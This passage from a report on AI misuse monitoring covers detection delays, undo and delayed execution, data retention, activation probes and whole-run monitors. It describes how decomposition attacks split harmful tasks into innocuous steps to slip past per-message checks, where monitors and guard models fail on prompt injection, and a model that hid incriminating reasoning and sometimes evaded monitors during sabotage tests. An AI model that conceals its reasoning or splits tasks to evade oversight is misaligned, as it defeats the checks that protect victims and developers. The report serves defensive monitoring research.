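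The calculation so far assumes that the monitor catches the theft. If the monitor has recall r, and a fraction h of the data is still lost when it catches a theft, the average loss is r × h + (1 − r). With 80% recall and a 17% loss in caught cases, the average is about a third of the data. More than half of that loss comes from thefts the monitor never flags, and greater speed would not reduce that part.

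The actual loss depends on both the share and the severity of the full harm. For a database of ten million customers, 17% is about 1.7 million people. Some harm can't be divided into shares. For example, a thief who copies one master password in the first second already has access to everything it opens.

### How fast intruders work

Incident-response companies, which victims call after a break-in, publish yearly figures on the speed of attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents and gives the time from first access to data theft as 72 minutes "in the fastest cases". KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that these cases were the fastest quarter of intrusions and that the figure was 285 minutes a year earlier.

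CrowdStrike (2026) measures an earlier stage, breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first point of entry to other parts of the victim's network. Criminals averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access. A developer that stopped an agent 30 minutes after first access would be in time to prevent theft in an attack that needs 72 minutes to reach the data, but in the four-minute case the theft would have begun at least 26 minutes earlier.

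Attacks were much slower in the 661 cases that Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyses, most of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Data theft typically came about 79 hours after the attack began and just under two hours before anyone detected the attack. Defenders therefore had three days of warning signs before the theft. In cases like these, recognising the early steps slightly better could prevent more harm than responding much faster at the end.

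Kutscher reports a median of 14 days between an intrusion and its discovery, and 122 days for both espionage and cases of North Korean IT workers. If a spy copied data at a steady rate over 122 days, next-day review would stop the copying before 1% was taken, but it would come too late to stop any of the copying in the three-hour theft. But these figures measure how long an intruder was present, and a spy could take the most valuable files on the first day.

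Sophos found that 88% of ransomware attacks and 79% of data thefts took place outside the victim's business hours, so a review team that worked only during those hours would find many alerts already hours old. Developers with customers around the world need reviewers at all hours anyway. Reviewers also can't safely leave minor alerts until later, because some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

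These measurements provide little evidence about AI agents specifically. They mostly cover attacks in 2025, and the companies disagree about how much AI contributed to them. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike say AI accelerated attacks. Sophos' responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. All four companies sell security services, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, so the two more sceptical accounts deserve some weight.

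Individual cases suggest that agents can be quicker. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack from November 2025. Sysdig, the cloud security company that published this account, also recorded an intrusion in May 2026 in which an agent did the work after the initial break-in. The whole attack took less than an hour, and the agent copied the database in under two minutes. Two cases cannot establish an average, but the second resembles the middle column of the table above, with a long preparation and a short theft. To prevent the theft, a reviewer would have had to stop the agent during the preparation.

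### Undo and damage confinement

Software can also make more actions tolerate late detection. *GoEX* (Patil et al., 2024), an early proposal, suggested that people should judge the results of an agent's actions afterwards instead of supervising each step. Since this lets some bad actions through, it proposed two protections. The first is undo, which files and databases often allow directly. For other actions, the software that runs the agent can prepare for undo, for example by keeping a copy of an email before the agent deletes it. The second is damage confinement, which covers actions that can't be undone by giving the agent so little access that even a mistake does little damage.

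In *L3M*, the software saves a file's old contents before an agent changes it, and at the end of each turn it bundles the saved versions so that the user can restore them together. The software cannot undo sending code to another server or making a request to a website, so a person approves the permitted servers and sites in advance, and the software then treats these actions as safe. Like an approval prompt, this does not stop a criminal, who would put their own server on the list.

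Other systems borrow from the saga. SagaLLM, as *POLAR* describes it, prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans a task, and runs those actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS divides repair work into small batches and has a separate agent undo a batch if a measure of severity requires it.

Restoring an agent to an earlier point can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, then makes an error, and the software restores it to a point before the payment. The agent no longer has a record of the payment, so it pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which surveys such systems, warns of this kind of repetition and says the software must record which effects have already reached the outside world. It also notes that Planarian, a system that reverses remote changes through compensating actions, works only if those actions exist and succeed.

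Agents can rarely undo what they have done outside their own system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that reversing outside effects such as payments was even rarer. The survey also notes that when an agent acts, the software has to record the information needed to reverse the action. A developer that discovers misuse a week later cannot create those records.

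Even good undo software helps much less against misuse than against mistakes. After a mistake, the user wants the action reversed and usually has the authority to reverse it. A criminal wants the damage to last, and the damaged systems belong to a victim who may not know an agent was involved. The developer has no authority to restore the victim's files, but it can warn the victim, and a full record of the agent's commands would show which files to restore and which passwords to change.

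### Delayed execution and option value

A delay before an action takes effect protects victims even when the user is malicious. Cordon, another system in the survey, lets an agent work on a shadow copy and collects its outside effects in an outbox, releasing them only after a check. Once released, they are still irreversible, but if the hold lasts at least as long as the detection delay, every theft the monitor recognises is stopped before any data leaves.

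The developer can impose such a hold only where it controls how output leaves the agent's environment. If it hosts the environment, it can queue outgoing files. If the agent works on the criminal's own computer, the developer can withhold the model's next command, but it cannot hold or recall the result of a command it has already sent.

Delays also slow down legitimate users. A 30-minute wait at each of 100 steps would add 50 hours to a 30-hour job. A developer would therefore have to limit delays to a few irreversible actions, such as sending a large archive to a new address, and let edits and test runs proceed immediately.

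Economists have a general argument for treating irreversible actions differently. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. An owner who preserves the area can still develop it later, after learning more, but cannot undo development. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be reduced to reflect the options it removes, even for someone who does not mind risk. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping such a choice open.

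For example, an agent might be able to save $100 in storage costs by deleting an old archive. There is a 10% chance that someone still needs the archive, in which case deleting it causes a loss of $800. Deleting it now has an expected benefit of $100 − $80 = $20, so this is better than never deleting it. But if the agent can wait a day at a cost of $1 and learn whether anyone needs the archive, it will delete only in the 90% of cases where nobody does. The expected benefit is then $90 − $1 = $89. Before subtracting the cost of waiting, the option to decide later is worth $90 − $20 = $70.

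Now suppose a backup can be restored for $5. Deleting immediately then has an expected benefit of $90 − $0.50 = $89.50, slightly more than waiting. The delay is unnecessary because the deletion can be undone, which is the economic case for letting agents act freely where someone can reverse the result.

When the concern is misuse, a delay gives the monitor or a reviewer time to check the action. The delay is most useful when the possible loss is large and the review is likely to distinguish a thief from an honest user. If the monitor would miss the theft anyway, the delay slows every user without preventing it.

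The argument also assumes that waiting does no lasting damage, which is not always true in security work. If a defender's agent finds an intruder copying a database but has to wait half an hour to cut the connection, the intruder can keep copying for that half hour, and the defender cannot undo that either.

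## What the developer can see of an agent's work

A monitor can assess only the information it receives. When the software company's agent repairs the failed update, the model runs on the developer's servers, but the commands usually run on the company's machines. A program on those machines, such as Claude Code, sends the user's instructions to the model. The model replies with a tool call, for example a command to list the running servers. The program runs the command and sends back the result, and the exchange repeats until the task is finished.

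The developer therefore receives the prompts, tool calls and tool results in the normal course of business. The model has no memory between calls, so the program usually resends the earlier messages with each call, unless it shortens or summarises them. A request late in the run may contain most of the trajectory, so a classifier can be run on that request alone and still take into account how the run developed. The request does not show the account's earlier runs or the activity of other accounts.

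Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the developer can read this "chain of thought" even if the user can't. It may reveal a purpose that the command alone does not, but it is becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. However, the testers mostly told the model to avoid detection, and the tests concern a model that hides its own conduct. A criminal's purpose may still be plain from the instructions and commands.

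The developer can also use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A small classifier trained on these numbers, called a probe, can estimate whether the model is dealing with something like malware. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Storing the activations of every run would take a lot of space, so a probe normally has to work while the model is running.

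Finally, the developer has data about the customer. OpenAI distinguishes a customer's content from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics and billing information. Its servers also receive the network address each request comes from. These data help to identify who is behind an account, though they don't reveal what the agent did. The developer can keep them even for customers whose prompts it deletes.

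### Work outside the developer's view

When an agent runs a repair script already on the company's server, the developer can see the command and whatever the script prints, but not what else the script did unless the agent also opened the file. If the user does part of the job by hand, the developer cannot independently check that the results sent back are genuine. The developer also cannot see work done with another company's model, or with an open-weight model on the user's own computer. If an intruder divides an attack between two developers' models, each developer has only part of the evidence.

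A developer can see more of an agent's work when it supplies the computer as well as the model. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer. A company that runs the computer could record file changes and network traffic in addition to the model's messages. It would then hold even more of the user's private data.

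Agents that work for long periods also need stored data to function. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing software flaws, keeps source code and other session data for up to seven days so that it can resume a long scan, but clears the source code within seconds of finishing. Google's Deep Research agent keeps its session data for seven days, and customers cannot turn this off. OpenAI's hosted service for agents is not eligible for zero data retention and stores the state of a task until the customer deletes it.

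### What the developers keep

Under zero data retention, the developer processes a customer's prompts and responses without storing them. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer can't go back and compare requests, which matters for asynchronous review and for detecting misuse spread over many runs. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze of two conversations that could each come from a defender: someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

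The table gives the terms that applied in November 2026. The Google rows come from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, and the Anthropic row from Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

| Service | What is kept by default | For how long | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can have their content excluded |
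| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Prompts and responses | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for some businesses |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Prompts, if a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses, at Google's choice | Up to 30 days | No human review for customers with a Master Agreement |
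| Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Projects approved for zero retention, where the model's developer offers it |

The terms for the most capable models tightened during 2026. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, it began to require data retention for them on every cloud platform that offers them. Customers with zero retention can keep it for other Claude models, including the Opus line. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, the list of models that Google logs in full contained only Claude models in August. By November, it also included four families of OpenAI models.

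OpenAI kept zero retention available for its most capable models, but it can notify a particular customer in writing that a model is no longer eligible. Under one option, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires review. Under another, which OpenAI uses only to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff can read content that a classifier has flagged.

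Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a developer must store data for "a meaningful period of time" to connect misuse across sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not explain why that period should be 30 days. A 30-day log would easily cover a three-hour theft, but only about a quarter of the 122 days that the typical espionage intrusion in Mandiant's cases went undiscovered. The comparison is rough, since a spy may use an AI model for only part of an intrusion, and Anthropic keeps flagged material for longer. Still, if a slow campaign raises no flag in its first month, the developer will have no record of how it began.

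### Clouds and shared keys

Many customers buy access to a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft and never deal with its developer directly. The cloud company may then hold the logs. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that data from its most capable models stays in Amazon's systems for customers using Bedrock and in Google's for customers using Google's agent platform. Google requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Without such a rule, the developer might have the least evidence of how people misuse its model, even though it knows the model best. The cloud company also bills the customer, so the developer may know less about who is paying.

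Other companies build products on a developer's model and send all their users' requests through one API key. A coding service with 50,000 users may look to the developer like a single busy account. If one of those users is a criminal, the developer sees the harmful requests mixed in with everyone else's, and cancelling the key would also cut off the other 49,999. OpenAI's API lets such a company attach a scrambled identifier to each user's requests, so OpenAI can single out one user without learning their name. This relies on the company to assign identifiers honestly and to check who its users are.

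Zero data retention makes monitoring harder. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. This in effect delegates part of the monitoring to companies that may lack OpenAI's classifiers and investigators. Anthropic limits its temporary zero-retention offer mainly to customers' internal applications, although some companies that build products on Claude can extend it to their business customers on agreed terms.

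### The privacy cost

A developer can usually learn more from an agent's log than from a chat log. The repository agent reads configuration files, passwords and perhaps customer records that nobody typed into a prompt, and an agent with access to an email account reads messages from people who never agreed to the developer's terms. A thief could steal any copy of this material, or a court could demand it. OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times, according to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

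Some businesses cannot accept data retention even if they trust the developer. A bank or law firm may have to notify its clients and change its contracts before another company can store their data, and rules may restrict who can see legal advice or drug-safety reports. Anthropic predicted in a risk report that its 30-day retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business.

Developers first responded by limiting who can read the data and how long they keep it. Anthropic says its staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. These measures reduce the number of people who see private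 material, but they don't satisfy a customer whose obligations forbid outside storage.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore built systems that let software search a customer's history without giving the developer's staff access to it. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep the 30 days of data in its own cloud account and hold the encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that an early version was due to reach customers in late November 2026. Anthropic's software makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. If it finds a likely attack, it sends the customer an alert with details of the transcript. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the data.

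OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to share the underlying content.

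These designs suit the case of a stolen key, because the customer wants the thief gone and can check at once whether its own staff made the requests. They are less convincing when the customer is the offender, because the alert would reveal that someone had noticed the misuse, and the customer would be unlikely to share the evidence. OpenAI would then have to decide what to do based only on a category and a severity score. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI gave few details of how it would handle false positives when it previewed the system in August. That is a serious gap, because OpenAI's reviewers cannot read the transcript to weed out false alarms unless the customer shares it.

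Customers also have to trust the scanning software, which must decrypt the text to check it. A promise that no employee can read the data is therefore weaker than a promise that none of the developer's systems can. OpenAI is testing a further step, Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts and responses from the company even while the model processes them. It relies on confidential computing, in which a protected part of the hardware shields data from whoever operates the machine. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported in November that only a few customers had access and that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, argues that such technology can improve safety and privacy together, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

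### Clio and what followed

An older approach studies use in bulk rather than case by case. Anthropic described its system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model reads each conversation and extracts a few attributes, such as the topic and the user's request, with instructions to leave out personal details. Clio converts these summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and groups them into clusters. Another model writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that could identify someone.

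An analyst might learn in this way that many people ask for help with cloud permissions, without reading any conversations. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of spam accounts whose requests looked unremarkable one by one. But Clio leaves out clusters below a minimum size to protect unusual users, and a lone intruder with a new method would probably fall below that size. Clio is therefore better at showing investigators where to look than at catching a particular theft. Anthropic also excluded customers with zero-retention agreements, whom other reviews of stored data couldn't cover either.

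Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions to omit personal details, which they can fail to do. In 2025 Google researchers proposed Urania, which groups conversations in a similar way but adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. This gives a firmer privacy guarantee, but it makes the results less detailed and rare events even harder to see. The scanning systems of 2026 instead report on a specific customer, because enforcement requires it, and protect privacy by restricting who receives the report.

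### Confidentiality against freedom of action

A developer that can't review an agent's work afterward has to rely more on restricting what the agent can do in advance. A customer who insists on confidentiality may therefore have to accept an older model, more blocked requests or fewer permitted tasks, while one who wants more freedom may have to accept logging. Google's terms make this exchange explicit. Google logs ordinary Gemini use only after it has been flagged, but reserves the right to log all prompts and responses for the version of Gemini 4 Argon that permits more cybersecurity work. Full logging also applies to Claude Opus on Google Cloud, but only when a customer uses it through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

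Some customers can get both, such as the organisations that keep their exemption from retention in Anthropic's programme. The new scanning systems are also for businesses. Individuals have less choice, because OpenAI's zero-retention terms don't cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic already retained conversations on its consumer plans before June. In place of readable logs, a large bank offers a developer a known identity, a security team that can investigate alerts, and a contract the bank doesn't want to lose. An independent security researcher with confidential clients may have none of these, and can end up with both the logging and the stricter limits.

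## Classifiers that judge a whole sequence of actions

A developer that can see an agent's work still has to decide which runs are misuse. It could check each message or command separately and stop the agent when one looks harmful. A user can get around these checks with a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task into steps that look harmless. In the InnovateCorp example, the user first asks the agent to look up the staff portal, draft an email from the IT department and open an email account. An office worker might ask for any of these, but together they are preparation for stealing passwords.

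Pramod and colleagues put this in terms of probability. If h is the harmful goal, m_t the message at step t and τ_(t−1) the record before it, the attacker wants

P(h | m_t) ≈ 0 while P(h | τ_(t−1), m_t) → 1

The message alone gives almost no sign of the goal, but anyone who has read the earlier messages can be nearly certain of it. A better model would not help a monitor that checks each message separately, because the evidence is in the earlier messages.

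A monitor that read only the agent's current message still flagged 78% of the attacks in their benchmark, probably because most contain at least one step that looks bad by itself, such as logging in with somebody else's password. Single-step checks are therefore worth having, but reading the whole record reduced the share of missed attacks from 22% to between 4% and 7%.

Their false alarms also add up over a long run, as auto mode's do. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) considers a check that wrongly flags 5% of legitimate steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in a run of ten steps and 64% in a run of twenty. Errors within a run are often related, and if they are not independent, the ten-step figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Gao concludes that developers should measure false alarms per task, because a false alarm can stop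 a user's job halfway even if the monitor judged most of the steps correctly.

### What a monitor sees, when it scores and what it judges

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its view, its cadence, and what it scores. The view is the part of the record the monitor can read, which may be the latest message, everything so far, or only the text from the user and the tools. The cadence is how often it gives a score, for example after every message or only after the agent's own. The score might measure how malicious the user's requests are when taken together, or how malicious the agent's current action is.

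Most of the monitors they tested are language models that give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The first flag comes at

t\* = min{t ∈ C : σ_t ≥ θ}

where C is the set of messages the monitor scores, σ_t is its score at message t and θ is the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse and interrupts more legitimate work.

A monitor needs more computation to judge a whole sequence of actions than to judge each message separately. In a run of 100 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 100 messages. If it rereads the whole record every time a message arrives, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages. Scoring only the agent's messages reduces this total, but it still grows roughly with the square of the run's length.

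The extract-and-evaluate design limits what the monitor has to judge. A language model picks out suspicious quotations from the record, and a second call assigns a score based only on those quotations and the task description. This design was among the best in the benchmark, although the second call receives much less information than the other whole-record monitors do.

Asking a monitor to reason at length before scoring was a poor use of money. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful run above a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On decomposition attacks, step-by-step reasoning made the monitor write 38 to 113 times as much text, but it raised AUC by at most 0.036 with one model and slightly lowered it with the other.

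### Probes as a first stage

Running a language model on every step takes a lot of compute, so developers often screen every step with a check that uses less. The language model reads the preceding record only when this check finds something suspicious.

The low-compute check can be a probe on the model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains how to make one. The developer runs example texts through the model and records the activations for each token (a word or part of a word) at a layer near the middle. The developer then trains a small classifier, such as a logistic regression, to tell harmful examples from harmless ones using those activations. When the probe is in use, a score above the threshold triggers a response.

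The Gemini probes outperformed language-model monitors at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy improved further when the probe handled the clear cases and a language model handled the uncertain 8%, though the error bars are wide. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports a larger saving in computation, about a million times. It also found that probes detect malicious requests better when the developer ends the text with an instruction to classify the request. However, it tested only chat-style requests and describes the extension to tool-call records as conjecture.

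A probe has no access to secret intentions. Gao points out that the model computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain information about the outcome that the input lacks. A reader with unlimited skill could predict the outcome from the same text at least as well as the probe.

According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic runs a probe on all traffic to Claude Opus 5 and sends flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. NeuralTrust also says that OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra pauses a reply if the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming, while a separate check decides whether to block it.

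OpenAI uses a similar design to monitor its own models in training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run on every token the model produces. They pass possible problems to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators, which read the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, so the whole system needs a lot of computation even though the first stage needs little. In August 2026 OpenAI required this monitoring for tool-using training and evaluations of its stronger models, and for all tool use by Astra, which it had not yet released. Because the requirement covers OpenAI's internal work, the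 20% figure might not apply to customers' agents.

### Rules as a first stage

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) show in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* that the first stage can also consist of ordinary rules. Their software checks each action before the agent carries it out. Some rules apply to a single action, such as a shell command that contains a certain pattern. Others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then being about to send something out.

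If a rule fires, the software pauses the action while a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examines it. The model receives the agent's most recent records, the original task and a description of the rule, and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the software flags the run, blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

Zhang and colleagues did not write the rules by hand. They began with a single rule that selected any action that could change something or send information out. Another instance of the model studied the system's mistakes on practice runs, then proposed new rules and new instructions for the auditor. They kept a revision only if it raised

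J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀

where TPR is recall, FPR is the false-positive rate, C is the cost in tokens and C₀ is the cost at the start. A change that doubled the original cost would have to gain ten percentage points of recall, or avoid as many false alarms, to pay for itself.

The classifier was tested on 81 unsafe and 68 safe recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of simulated office tasks in which the agent may cause harm through a malicious request or its own carelessness.

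| Method | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rule and instructions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens than a full audit, and its recall was about nine percentage points lower. Before tuning, the system audited nearly three times as many actions but caught half as many unsafe runs. The auditor's instructions therefore probably mattered at least as much as the choice of actions to audit.

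The drop in false alarms from 11.8% to 5.9% is uncertain because it is a change from eight runs to four, out of 68. On a separate validation set, the tuned system flagged 24.2% of the safe runs, twice as many as before tuning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to harmless runs that were repeatedly judged suspicious. A developer could not base an alarm policy for millions of customers on these results.

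The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the rules never selected the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the record identified only by the number of the page element, which gave the rules no information about what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the rules passed the relevant actions to the auditor, but it judged them too leniently.

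A two-stage design can miss misuse at either stage. Its recall is the share of misuse that the first stage selects, multiplied by the share of those cases that the second stage recognises. If the rules select 90% of harmful runs and the auditor recognises 80% of those, the system catches 72%, and a better auditor could not raise that above 90%. False alarms shrink in the same way, because a legitimate run is flagged only if the first stage selects it and the second stage judges it harmful. A developer should therefore make the first stage overcautious, as Anthropic did with the fast filter in auto mode.

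Zhang and colleagues also simulated two attacks on systems of several agents, one to steal a secret key and one to destroy a database. The gated audit caught all ten runs of each attack before the harmful action, raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs, and used more than 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. However, the harmless runs were an easy test, since the rules fired only once across all 20. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding legitimate sensitive operations in future. Runs in which a company's agents routinely delete old databases, for example, would be a harder test.

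### Choosing the threshold

A monitor can rank runs very well and still be of little use at a false-positive rate the developer can accept. Gao tested monitors that combine activations with visible text on two sets of single requests. Their AUCs were 0.957 and 0.935, but at thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 5%, they detected only 64% and 72% of the cases.

The result for an agent was worse. Gao used a probe to predict whether a small open-weight model would obey an instruction that an outsider had planted in a tool result. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The main monitors in this test raised false alarms about 19% to 20% of the time, with thresholds meant to allow 10%. The test was unusually strict because Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one case. It also had fewer positive cases than Gao had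 required in advance. Even so, the result suggests that a high AUC is not enough to justify approving a probe.

Setting a reliable threshold takes a minimum number of legitimate examples. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the false-positive rate is no higher than α, a developer using Gao's method needs at least

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent examples. For a 5% rate and 95% confidence this is 59. For a rate of one in a thousand it is 2,995. A large developer handles that many runs quickly, but it also has to know that they are legitimate and that future runs will resemble them. A new model or a new kind of customer could break the second condition overnight.

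### Early flags on decomposition attacks

In the most direct comparison of ways to judge whole runs, Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on their synthetic records, allowing each to flag at most 10% of legitimate runs. The table shows five of the configurations, all running on the open-weight model Gemma 4. "Timely" means the first flag fell inside the harm window.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition attacks flagged | Timely flags | AUC on prompt injections |
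|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | Action | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Whole record | Intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Whole record | Agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Quotations from the record | Agent's conduct | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |
| User and tool text only | Intent of the tasks | 94% | 14% | 0.51 |

On decomposition attacks, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful runs, but only 14% to 50% of the harmful runs had a timely first flag. Almost all of the shortfall came from flags raised before the window for a timely flag opened, and no monitor in the detailed timing analysis had more than 3% late flags.

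Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of the early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, but the benchmark had labelled the harm as starting slightly too late. One was a plain mistake. The monitors had mostly predicted correctly where the run was heading, but they lost credit because the benchmark does not count an unsent phishing email as harm.

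Some flags were early only because the monitor that judged the intent of the tasks scored every message, including the user's. It often flagged the user's harmful request, one message before the agent agreed to it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its share of timely flags rose from 17% to 41%.

The timely shares are also somewhat inflated, because each monitor's threshold was chosen to give the best result on the test itself. Pramod and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds set in advance on separate legitimate runs. For the monitor that read the whole record and judged the agent's current action, the timely share fell from 43% to 21%, while it flagged another 74% of attacks early. If early flags count as successes, this monitor would have stopped about 95% of the attacks before the final step. It also flagged 13% of legitimate runs,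 more than the intended 10%.

The timing score therefore measures disruption more than missed harm. When the user is a criminal, stopping the agent during the preparation does little harm and helps the victim. Early stops disrupt legitimate users who do similar preparation, such as a security team that drafts a fake phishing email to train its own staff. The benchmark's legitimate runs are ordinary multistep tasks, so a monitor that flags 10% of them might flag a much larger share of a security team's work.

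Flagging even 10% of legitimate runs would be too many for most services. When the limit was 2%, the three main monitors running on Gemma had no usable threshold in five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type, because even the strictest one flagged more than 2% of legitimate runs. This happens when a monitor gives many harmless runs its highest score, so no threshold can separate them from the harmful ones. Misuse is rare among real customers, so a developer would need a rate well below 2% to be able to review every flag.

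### Judging words or actions

The table also shows that the question a monitor answers can matter more than how much it reads. On prompt injections, the monitor that read the whole record and judged the intent of the tasks had an AUC of 0.52, about the same as guessing. A monitor that read the same record but was asked about the agent's action had an AUC of 0.985.

Every injection run contains a malicious instruction in a tool result, such as an email that the agent reads. In the harmful runs the agent obeys it, and in the legitimate runs the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. A monitor that judges the words in the record finds the same malicious instruction in both. On Gemma, the monitor that judged intent gave the maximum score of 10 to 63% of the legitimate injection runs.

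Guard models, which companies train to classify text as safe or unsafe, had the same problem to a lesser degree. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from 0.91 on decomposition attacks to 0.80 on injections, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.90 to 0.63. Their lists of forbidden content have no category for an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave. When Pramod and colleagues gave Llama Guard a list of policies written for the benchmark, its result on injections did not improve.

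Prompt injection harms the user, so it is a different problem from a customer deliberately misusing an agent. But a monitor for misuse also encounters malicious text in legitimate work. An incident responder may ask an agent to analyse a phishing email or a piece of malware, and a monitor that reacts to the text could flag the responder as an attacker. Judging the agent's action instead of the text should reduce these false alarms with little loss of detection. On decomposition attacks, this change lowered the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.952.

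Judging actions takes a more capable monitor, however. When the action-judging monitor was a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), it had an AUC of 0.98 on injections. With a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family, the AUC fell to 0.81 on injections but was 0.90 on decomposition attacks. A developer that uses a very small monitor to save money may therefore miss the weakness if it tests on only one kind of attack.

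### Runs in which the agent refuses

Monitors also flag many runs in which the agent refuses to do anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful runs up to a chosen point and then had the agent refuse to continue. When it refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the runs on most models, compared with the 10% of legitimate runs they were allowed to flag.

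These monitors had already flagged the preparation before the agent refused, and they almost never flagged the refusal itself. The monitor that read the whole record and judged the intent of the tasks did worse, flagging 82% to 99% of such runs with nine of the ten models used to run it. It typically gave the refusal a score between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. When an agent says it will not continue because the task looks like fraud, it gives such a monitor more evidence that the task is fraud.

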